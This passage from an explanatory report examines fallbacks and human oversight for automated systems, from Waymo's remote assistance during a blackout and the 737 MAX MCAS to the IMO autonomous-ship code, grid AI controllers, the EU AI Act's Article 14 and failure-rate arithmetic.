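Both sides agreed that Waymo relied too much on first responders to move its cars. According to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), the head of the city's emergency management department said first responders were becoming the company's default roadside assistance. The article also describes a robotaxi that could not get past traffic near a fire in Redwood City the previous August, even with remote help. The highway patrol drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. In Austin, an officer took much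 less time to move a car that was obstructing an ambulance crew on its way to a shooting. Waymo estimated that the whole episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, when it would have more capacity, or how many remote operators it has per car. The last refusal is odd, since the company had published its number of agents and its fleet size two weeks earlier. It may have wanted to keep the ratio for particular cities or times of day private.

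#### Waymo's changes

Waymo's main change was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, with fewer checks. This reduces the number of requests in the queue. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first, which changes the order of the requests. These changes don't add agents, but Waymo says it has also improved its ability to bring in extra staff.

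Fewer checks should help in the next blackout, but each one was meant to catch a possible mistake, and Waymo has not published how often an agent's answer changed what the car did. Police officers also direct traffic by hand during long power cuts, and Waymo's cars still had trouble with this. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that Waymo's November 2026 recall covered junctions under manual control as well as closed freeway lanes.

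### Is advice a kind of driving?

Waymo says that its agents advise and the software drives. Koopman thinks this distinction lets companies avoid responsibility. Someone who tells a car that a light is green, or that a shape on a crossing is only a shadow, has made a decision that could kill a pedestrian, even if they have no steering wheel. Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds each time it requests help.

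Comparing a Waymo agent to a Level 2 driver goes too far, because the agent does not watch the road throughout and cannot take over. But Koopman's main point holds for the red-light case, in which the agent supplied the most important fact. He would make the manufacturer responsible whenever its software accepts bad advice. He thinks software that cannot handle a situation should hand over fully to a qualified human driver. He also wants every remote operator to be licensed for the type of vehicle involved, and companies to record who gave which advice.

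Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive and a former head of Google's self-driving project, has long argued that the driving intelligence must be on the vehicle because no company can tolerate a dead spot in the network. He also rejects the Teamsters union's demand for a human in every truck cab. In Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* (2025), he calls trucking "a very dangerous job" and says the industry could move people into dispatch and terminal work. His view of remote help is consistent with the rule that Brettin and colleagues propose, since both require a vehicle that can keep itself safe when no remote operator responds.

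Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who now runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that remote staff exist for the moments when the system does not respond as it should (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. A second control centre would help if the first lost power, and Waymo already has four. It would not reconnect cars that had lost their own connection, and it would shorten a queue for help only if it had spare agents.

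Koopman blames Waymo's problems during the blackout on an "operational management failure" rather than on the cars' software, and says the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The queue example supports this advice, because the backlog grows by 30 cars every minute the company delays. But suspending service does not clear the streets by itself, since each car still has to find somewhere to park. Koopman and Cummings both want companies to obtain further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, by proving that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman also suggests mock disaster drills with city officials. A useful drill would cut off the remote staff without warning and count how many cars reach the kerb on their own.

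## Fallbacks for aircraft, ships and trains

A robotaxi can stop as a last resort, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so its critical systems must be fail-operational. A ship can stop its engines, but wind and current will still move it unless it anchors. A train can nearly always brake to a halt, and the signalling keeps other trains away from it. The table gives rough times for hypothetical emergencies.

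| | Aircraft | Ship | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | On the ground | In port, at anchor, or adrift far from land and traffic | Stopped, preferably at a platform |
| Plenty of time | About 20 minutes of gliding from cruising height without engines | 5 hours, drifting at 2 knots towards a coast 10 nautical miles away | No fixed limit once stopped, unless there is a fire or passengers climb out |
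| Little time | Seconds, if the nose drops soon after take-off | 50 seconds, heading at 10 knots for a bank 250 metres away | 45 seconds and almost 1 km to stop from 160 km/h |
| Human role | Two pilots supervise and take over | A master supervises, on board or ashore | A driver, or control-room staff on a driverless line |

The time available varies widely within each column. A pilot or ship's master who is an adequate fallback in open sky or open water may be too slow near the ground or in a harbour.

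### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), and the pilots were the fallback if it misfired. MCAS used no machine learning. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. A high reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle sensors was enough to make MCAS move the stabiliser on the tail and lower the nose. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

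On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor set off MCAS again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines why Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as only "major", two categories below "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, correct it immediately and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which cuts power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that caused the movement. On the real flights,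 that fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews seemed to have several emergencies at once.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, require manufacturers to account for all the alerts a fault can cause. It also recommended that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The board's chairman told reporters that the recommendations included no analysis of the pilots' actions.

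A separate investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing later decided pilots could react within four seconds, which helped keep the failure in the "major" category. It also reports that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments after making MCAS more powerful. The NTSB's account is milder, and says pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after a change in 2016.

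Even a good human fallback can be inadequate if people need it often. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) reports that US authorities expected 99 of 100 crews to react successfully within ten seconds. If the 15 projected crashes all came from the remaining 1%, MCAS would have had to misfire about 1,500 times.

Pilots could also take the right action too late. The Ethiopian crew apparently cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but by then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then lowered the nose again.

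A different crew had survived the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them which switches to use. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

MCAS could have had a simpler automatic fallback, disconnecting when its two sensors disagreed, as the Airbus A310's slat and flap system does. This was possible because the aircraft could fly without MCAS, as the earlier Lion Air crew did. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots to such a disagreement, but the House investigation found that the alert did not work on most of the fleet.

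### Automatic emergency landing

Garmin's Autoland uses conventional automation as the fallback for the pilot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It then chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft and brings it to a stop.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and the system activated itself (FLYING, *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*). The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it engaged (heise online, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*). The FAA told ABC News that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control (*Small plane lands itself safely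 with Autoland system*, 2025). The aircraft landed safely. It flew on to Oklahoma City the next day (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*).

The pilots were conscious and could have intervened, so this was a supervised landing, not a rescue of people who could not fly. It is still good evidence that the system can manage a real descent and landing, but one success is little evidence of how often it would fail. The event also shows an advantage the system has over a second pilot. Loss of cabin pressure can incapacitate both pilots at once (a common-cause failure), but it does not affect a computer in the same way.

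### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, and a companion study of flights with only one pilot on board. In September 2024, researchers tested flying the cruise alone in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. They looked at workload, situational awareness and decision-making in normal flight and after failures.

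The researchers concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. AFM's headline overstates the finding, because EASA left open the possibility that better technology could change the conclusion. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that cockpits would first need systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups.

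An emergency landing system would help if the lone pilot collapsed, but it would not catch a healthy pilot's mistake. The sleeping pilot would be a weak fallback for anything urgent, since she would have to wake up, return to her seat and work out what was happening. The Lion Air flight that landed safely also suggests that an extra person can help because they are not busy flying.

### Certifying learned components

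Aviation software engineers normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement. They cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning therefore proposes "learning assurance". Under this approach, developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, test the network on data it has not seen, and check that it still works properly on the aircraft's computer.

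EASA's guidance paper covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) or works with a person who keeps overall authority (Level 2). It leaves more independent AI (Level 3) for later. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal to turn its guidance into formal specifications.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Test results continue to apply to a frozen network but may not apply to one that changes in flight. The FAA wants to begin with lower-risk uses and expand as experience grows.

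Starting with AI that assists people is sensible, but the safety argument then depends on those people. A pilot expected to catch a network's mistakes needs enough time and information to do so, and a manufacturer that just assumes the pilot will succeed repeats Boeing's error. A verified backup may be easier to justify for a narrow job, as with the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system.

### AI tools in air traffic control

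AI tools for air traffic controllers mostly predict traffic or suggest how to keep aircraft apart, and the controller decides what to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people in this position may have: taking over when the AI fails and noticing when its output is wrong. A controller who is good at taking over can still be bad at noticing errors, especially if nearly all the suggestions are good.

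Taking over also becomes harder if the tool lets managers give each controller more traffic. Suppose a controller can handle 14 aircraft alone but 20 with an AI tool, and each aircraft takes 15 minutes to cross her airspace. If the tool fails and neighbouring controllers immediately stop sending aircraft, about 1.3 leave each minute, so she has more traffic than she can handle for about four and a half minutes. Managers could limit her to 14 aircraft at all times, but then the tool would add no capacity. As a compromise, they could set the limit at the number she can keep apart without the tool for those few minutes, and test it by switching the tool off in a simulator.

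Controllers and pilots also need a rule for when a person and a machine disagree. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a controller told an airliner's crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system commanded a climb. They followed the controller and hit a cargo aircraft that was descending on its own system's command. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance system in such a conflict, because the two aircraft's systems coordinate their commands and a controller may not know them.

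### The IMO code for autonomous ships

Losing control of a ship is most dangerous near land. In March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore. Its crew dropped an anchor, but the ship hit a bridge about four minutes after losing power, killing six road workers. The same blackout in mid-ocean might have caused only a delay.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis of DNV, a company that checks ships against technical standards, defends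 the voluntary start as a way to gain experience with very different designs. National authorities will continue to approve ships case by case. Few crewless ships exist yet to learn from, and the best-known autonomous ship, Norway's *Yara Birkeland*, has operated under human supervision since 2022.

#### What happens when something fails

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) separates the limits of each system from the ship's "operational envelope", which covers what the ship as a whole can safely do. This produces three stages:

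1. *Degraded state.* One system leaves its own limits, but the ship remains within its envelope and can carry on.
2. *Fallback state.* The ship leaves its envelope and enters a state that its designers defined and tested beforehand.
3. *Contingency plan.* The fallback state is not enough, and the operator follows an emergency plan.

Designers choose a ship's fallback states, and a risky ship may need several independent ones. Anchoring equipment should work automatically or remotely so that a ship without a crew can anchor. Anchoring is possible only where the water is shallow enough, so a ship on a long voyage needs other fallback states.

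Under the code, a fallback state should also not create an "intolerable risk", a limit that the minimal risk condition for road vehicles lacks. But the code defines intolerable risk only as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so the authority approving the ship must set the limit.

#### The master and the remote operations centre

Every ship should have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master may work ashore in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one in charge at a time. Each needs long enough to understand the situation before taking over.

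A remote control centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. Only one location should be able to control a ship at any moment, and a failure at the centre should not leave the ship in an unsafe state. The connection between ship and centre should keep its full capacity after any single fault. If the connection is lost or an attacker compromises the centre, the ship can enter a fallback state. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system.

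The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Under the code, adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review, and a similar rule would be useful for robotaxi companies. Ship operators usually have more time to respond than car operators do, but several ships in busy channels could still need help at once.

The code says crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" automated functions without risk to the outcome, which seems unrealistic. No design can guarantee this for a master ashore who receives an alarm 50 seconds before a collision. The code also calls for "ample time" to understand the situation, but this may not be possible in a narrow channel, where an automatic response would have to come first.

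#### Legal criticism

Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that the main danger is a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible for a ship without having the information, time, authority or means to control it. Writing about AI in general, Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control. Leite Neves da Luz links the problem to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires countries to exercise effective control over ships flying their flag. He wants trials of the MASS Code to include failed overrides, poor connections and transfers between centres, because counting accident-free voyages would not show whether a master could intervene.

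A ship's master must help people in danger at sea when reasonably possible, even from an office ashore. The code calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew and a way for survivors on board to talk to the remote centre. But it states that the master should be on board if anyone else is. Under a literal reading of that rule, a crewless ship would break it by rescuing someone, so the binding version should include an exception.

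*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), which is based on a draft of the code, argues that requiring human oversight contradicts autonomy. The two seem compatible, since software can steer a ship by itself under specified conditions while a person supervises and can intervene. Friedman also asks whether pollution by an autonomous ship would count as pollution under the law of the sea, which defines it as something humans cause. The definition includes indirect causes, so it could probably cover a company that sends out a ship that later leaks oil. Her concern about data collection is harder to dismiss, because a ship's cameras and sensors could gather information that a coastal country considers a security threat, and the country might then deny that the ship has a right to pass through its waters.

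### Driverless metros and loss of signal

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s, mostly using conventional automation. Railway engineers classify operation without onboard staff as grade of automation 4 (GoA 4). Software starts and stops the train and opens its doors, while people in a control room watch the whole line. Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep people and objects off the track, so most of these trains do not need to recognise pedestrians.

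Each train receives permission to travel up to a certain point. Its onboard computer continually works out whether it can still stop before that point and brakes if necessary. If the train receives no valid message for a few seconds, it stops. Older signalling also defaults to stop. A current in the rails holds a relay in the "clear" position, and a train, a broken wire or a power cut interrupts the current and turns the signal red.

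This rule works better for trains than it did for the robotaxis in Wuhan. When a metro train stops, the control system still treats its section of track as occupied and keeps the next train out. If the entire radio network fails, the following trains stop too. But drivers behind a stopped robotaxi have to see it and react.

Stopping a train may strand its passengers. If a fault stops 20 trains with 500 people in each, staff have 10,000 passengers to look after, some of them in tunnels. Passengers who force the doors and climb out may face live rails and moving trains on the next track. Metro operators therefore send staff to drive stopped trains by hand to the next station. In a fire, stopping in a tunnel can be the worst choice. Nearly 300 people died in Baku in 1995 after a burning metro train stopped between stations. A burning train that can still move should usually continue to the next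 platform, so the automatic system must respond differently to smoke than to a lost signal.

### Learned obstacle detection on main lines

Main lines are harder to automate because they have level crossings, fallen trees and people on the track. A driverless train there may need to detect obstacles, probably with cameras and learned software. At 160 km/h, braking at 1 m/s², it needs almost a kilometre to stop. A freight train at 40 km/h, braking at 0.5 m/s², needs about 120 metres, which is much easier for cameras to cover.

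In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023), Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska made a safety argument for obstacle detection on slow freight trains. They started with the error rates of single detection channels, including neural networks and conventional image processing, then combined the channels in pairs and connected three pairs to a voter. Using statistics and a mathematical model of the whole system, they calculated that the rate of dangerous failures could be acceptable for some uses.

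The result depends on the three pairs failing independently, but the failures of the separately written programs were not independent. Fog could blind every camera on the train at once. Adding radar would therefore strengthen the argument, as would a rule that the train slows down when visibility is too short.

People also disagree about how good the detector has to be. One possible standard is the human driver, who often cannot stop in time either, because a fast train needs more distance to stop than the driver can see. By that standard, a detector that misses some distant obstacles could still be an improvement. But a driver also feels an impact, reports damaged track and helps passengers after a collision, so a railway that removes the driver needs someone or something else to do those jobs.

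## Fallbacks for traffic signals, power grids and other infrastructure

Engineers cannot treat "off" as the safe state for a power grid, because hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights would lose their supply, whereas a train that loses its signal can stop and wait. Instead, they add layers of conventional equipment that let the AI controller improve the service but prevent it from commanding the most dangerous states. This resembles runtime assurance, except that the last layer often has its own sensors and wiring.

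| | Traffic signal | Power grid | Water supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI controller does | Chooses which approach gets a green, and for how long | Proposes or makes switching changes | Schedules the pumps |
| Fixed limits on its choices | Minimum greens, yellows and crossing times | A simulated check that the grid would survive the next fault | Highest and lowest tank levels |
| Independent protection | Conflict monitor | Protective relays | Float switch that cuts off a pump |

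### The layers in a traffic signal

When a learned controller wants to end the main road's green, it sends a request to the signal controller in the roadside cabinet, which runs fixed logic. The logic first checks that the green has lasted its minimum time and that pedestrians can finish crossing. At 1.1 m/s, a 14-metre crossing takes about 13 seconds. Then it shows a yellow. For traffic at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), allowing one second to react and braking at 3 m/s², the yellow lasts

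1 + 13.9 / (2 × 3) = 3.3 seconds.

The side street gets a green light after the signals have been red in every direction for a second or two. The AI controller cannot shorten any of these steps.

The conflict monitor is a separate device in the same cabinet as the controller. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps to detect which are lit, and checks the greens against a list of those that may appear together. If two conflicting greens appear, it disconnects the controller from the lamps and makes them flash until a technician resets the monitor. Under US standards, it must react to a conflict that lasts more than 0.45 seconds and ignore one shorter than 0.2 seconds, so that electrical noise doesn't shut down junctions. Because it measures the lamp wires directly, it also catches a short circuit or faulty switch that the controller has not detected.

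Neither layer detects bad timings that break no rule. An AI controller could give a long queue only ten seconds of green at a time all afternoon, and the monitor would not react. Engineers can limit the delays by setting a maximum waiting time for each approach. They can also have the cabinet return to a stored timing plan if the AI controller stops responding. The junction then keeps working, and the signals switch to flashing only when the cabinet itself has a fault.

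In 2012, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a system called Surtrac control the traffic signals at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. It recalculated the timings every few seconds and applied them without human approval. On timed test drives, travel time was about 25% lower than under the previous plans, and waiting time was about 40% lower. Surtrac used optimisation rather than a trained network, so the trial is better evidence for the layered design than for learned control. Nine junctions were also far too few to reveal a change in crashes.

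Google's Green Light software suggests new traffic-signal timings based on driving patterns, and city engineers decide whether to use them. In 2023, Google reported that the project covered 70 junctions in 12 cities and could reduce stops by up to 30% in the best case.

### The layers in a power grid

A protective relay measures the current and voltage at one piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker if they indicate a fault. It typically clears a short circuit on a high-voltage line within about a tenth of a second, without a command from the control room or any AI controller.

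Relays protect equipment but don't ensure that customers keep power. Suppose three parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW), share a load of 180 MW. If lightning disables one, the other two carry 90 MW each. Now suppose an AI controller opens one line to relieve an overload elsewhere. No relay reacts, because the other two lines are still within their limits. If lightning then disables a second line, the last one has to carry all 180 MW, so its relay disconnects it and the area loses power.

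Grid operators follow the *N*−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. Software can simulate each proposed change and reject those that break the rule. A human operator then approves or refuses the rest, and protective relays remain active either way.

The French grid operator RTE has tested how well AI agents can run a power grid without a human operator, in a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. The agents control a simulated grid in five-minute steps by switching lines, rearranging substations and adjusting power plants. In one part of the 2020 contest, a simulated attacker disconnected lines. An agent scored 0 if it did no better than leaving the grid alone, about 80 if it kept the grid running through every test period, and up to 100 if it also cut costs. The winner, from Baidu, scored about 59 in the part with the attacker and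 about 26 in another part, where the mix of power sources varied.

These agents acted by themselves, but only in simulation. Newer agents may well do better, but a good average score would not show how they behave in a rare emergency. A 2021 edition of the contest rewarded agents for warning a human operator before losing control of the grid, which is closer to what control room staff need.

### When shutting down is the hazard

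Flashing lights prevent conflicting streams of traffic from getting green together, but they reduce a junction's capacity. If a junction can handle 3,000 vehicles an hour with working signals but only 1,500 as a four-way stop, and 2,500 arrive in an hour, then 1,000 will be waiting at the end of it, and these may include an ambulance. Delays can spread quickly when many signals fail together, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

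A partial shutdown of a power grid can be the least bad choice and still be deadly. During a winter storm in February 2021, many Texas power plants failed and the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, more plants would have disconnected to protect themselves, and the whole grid could have collapsed. The grid operator avoided this by ordering utilities to cut off customers, many of whom then had no heating for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from exposure to cold.

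If the grid's AI controller fails, its fallback must keep the grid running. Water supply allows more time, because a tank holding 2,000 cubic metres can supply 250 cubic metres an hour for eight hours after the pumps stop. But once the tank is empty, firefighters also lose their water, and low pressure can let contamination into the pipes.

### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives infrastructure operators voluntary advice on using AI securely in systems that control physical equipment. The US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart led the work, and published it jointly with security agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

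The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must intervene.

Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the failsafe, and include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency plans.

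The agencies are firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, mainly because they can produce plausible but false information. Caution is also needed when a model only summarises alarms, since an operator who acts on a false summary can cause the same harm. The agencies note that companies typically use language models on their business networks, with data exported from the control system. They recommend exporting this data without giving the AI lasting access to the control system. A model on the business network then has no direct way to open a circuit breaker, even if someone manipulates it.

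### What returning to manual control requires

In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

This worked because the companies had people who could reach the equipment and knew how to operate it. Other companies may have too few staff to do the same. If a company has 300 unstaffed substations and each visit takes 45 minutes including travel, 30 crews need 7.5 hours to visit them all, and ten crews need 22.5 hours. A city with 200 junctions with flashing signals needs at least 200 police officers to direct traffic at all of them, and more if the failure lasts longer than a shift.

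CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook safety information that the AI missed. They recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. They also argue that involving operators in decisions keeps them in practice. This seems plausible for operators who work out their own answer before looking at the AI's, but less so for those who only press "approve". The guidance does not specify a minimum staffing level or how often people should practise without AI.

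North American reliability standards for conventional grids require at least two hours of restoration training every two years for field staff with unusual tasks in the restoration plan. That may be enough to refresh people's memory of a procedure, but it is hardly enough to maintain a skill they no longer use at work. A control room could schedule regular shifts without AI when demand is low and rehearse the difficult cases in a simulator.

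Practice does not help if the AI controller has let a company load its power lines more heavily than operators could manage without it. Air traffic controllers have the same problem when automation has let them take on extra aircraft. The power company has to either keep some capacity in reserve or be able to reduce the load quickly.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

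- understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

The article does not require a person to approve every action. On a power grid, the stop button should halt the AI controller while conventional control keeps the electricity flowing.

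#### Which infrastructure it covers

The duty covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this to operators that a national government has identified as critical. A small town's signals might therefore fall outside the rule even if they use the same software as a large city's.

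The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classes AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic. One reason it gives is that a signal-control AI prevents head-on collisions between crossing streams. In a conventional cabinet, the fixed logic and the conflict monitor prevent those collisions. This matters because, under the draft guidelines, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The other reason, that a malfunction could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances, is stronger because a conflict monitor does not prevent gridlock.

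High-risk systems are harder to identify in power grids. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but AI that warns the control room of impending outages is not if it is only one precaution among several. The Commission reasons that a false warning from the second kind would not cause an outage, but it does not discuss what happens if the system fails to give a warning. In August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without its operators noticing. Over the next two hours, lines in the area disconnected one after another, and the outages spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power. The software was conventional and only supposed to inform operators, but they depended on it.

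#### When it applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty for infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date will not move automatically if technical standards are late. The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission drafted its guidelines before this change, so their examples may need revision.

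Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes critics who fear that companies will rush products to market before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include city-run traffic signals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are exempt until then. Private grid companies have no such deadline, and grid equipment can stay in service for decades.

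### Can people check decisions fast enough?

Besides requiring human approval to restore service, Sharma and Pursiainen propose that people supervise steady operations and predictive maintenance, and control strategy during large failures or cyberattacks. A system may have to switch between these forms of oversight or use several at once. They argue for this approach but present no data. They acknowledge that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis, which is when their proposal relies on it most.

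Whether an operator's approval provides any protection depends on how long a proper check takes. Suppose one in 100 proposed switching changes is harmful. The operator needs two minutes to check each proposal and catches 80% of the harmful ones she checks. When she runs out of time, she approves the rest unchecked.

| | Quiet day | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per hour | 6 | 120 |
| Proposals she can check per hour | 30 | 30 |
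| Share checked | 100% | 25% |
| Harmful proposals approved | One every 83 hours | About one an hour |

During the storm, the operator approves 80 times as many harmful changes per hour, even though the AI performs no worse. She could refuse every change she has not checked. That would be reasonable if the changes only saved money, but refusing changes that would reconnect a hospital also does harm.

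People cannot individually approve an AI's traffic signal decisions, because 200 junctions each making one every five seconds produce 144,000 an hour. They can only approve limits in advance, such as the longest wait on a side street, and then check whether the results are acceptable. Grid operators could do the same for small, reversible changes and save their attention for those that are hard to undo. Individual approval is better suited to restoring power after an outage, because crews reconnect an area in stages and the AI can wait for an answer before proposing the next stage.

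A company can test its own arrangement cheaply by mixing deliberately harmful proposals into a simulator exercise, sending them at the rate expected in a storm, and counting how many the operators reject. It can also check approval times in its records. If a proper check takes two minutes and most approvals arrive within five seconds, the operators are not properly checking most of the proposals they approve.

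## Estimating how often a fallback will fail

Counting the harmful proposals that grid operators approve in an exercise gives a failure rate for one human fallback. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how often the grid needs the fallback and how often its failure hurts someone. For any fallback, human or automatic, the basic calculation is

rate of harm = rate of demands × chance that the fallback fails on a demand × chance that the failure causes harm.

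Suppose a robotaxi needs its fallback once every 10,000 miles, the fallback fails on one demand in 1,000, and one failure in ten injures somebody. The injury rate per mile is then

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000,000,

or one injury per 100 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would cover that distance in a little over seven months.

The count of demands has to include those the car does not detect. A company that counts only the occasions when its fallback started will leave out every silent failure and underestimate the risk.

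Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW used a similar formula for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The engineers calculate the risk of each dangerous scenario and add up the results. In one example, with illustrative numbers, another vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, and the chance that this leads to a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 in 100,000, which gives 1.12 such injuries per million hours. The limit is the total rate for human drivers, 0.15 per million hours in the example, so this scenario alone exceeds it more than sevenfold. Further analysis showed that the car's speed mattered most. Since the blocking vehicles came from congested neighbouring lanes, the engineers limited how much faster the car could go than the traffic beside it.

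The basic formula leaves out injuries that happen when the fallback works as designed. If one in 1,000 successful stops leads to an injury, for example from a rear-end collision, the robotaxi above causes about one injury per 10 million miles this way, ten times as many as its failed fallbacks cause. *Automated vehicles* (2026) suggests keeping automated cars out of areas where they can drive but where even a correct stop would be too risky.

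### Three thousand demands without a failure

If a fallback fails on one demand in 1,000, its chance of handling *n* independent demands without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about 3,000 demands. Observing no failures in 3,000 demands therefore supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because a worse fallback would have had less than a 5% chance of that result. At one demand per 10,000 miles, 3,000 demands take 30 million miles.

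Any failure along the way raises the requirement:

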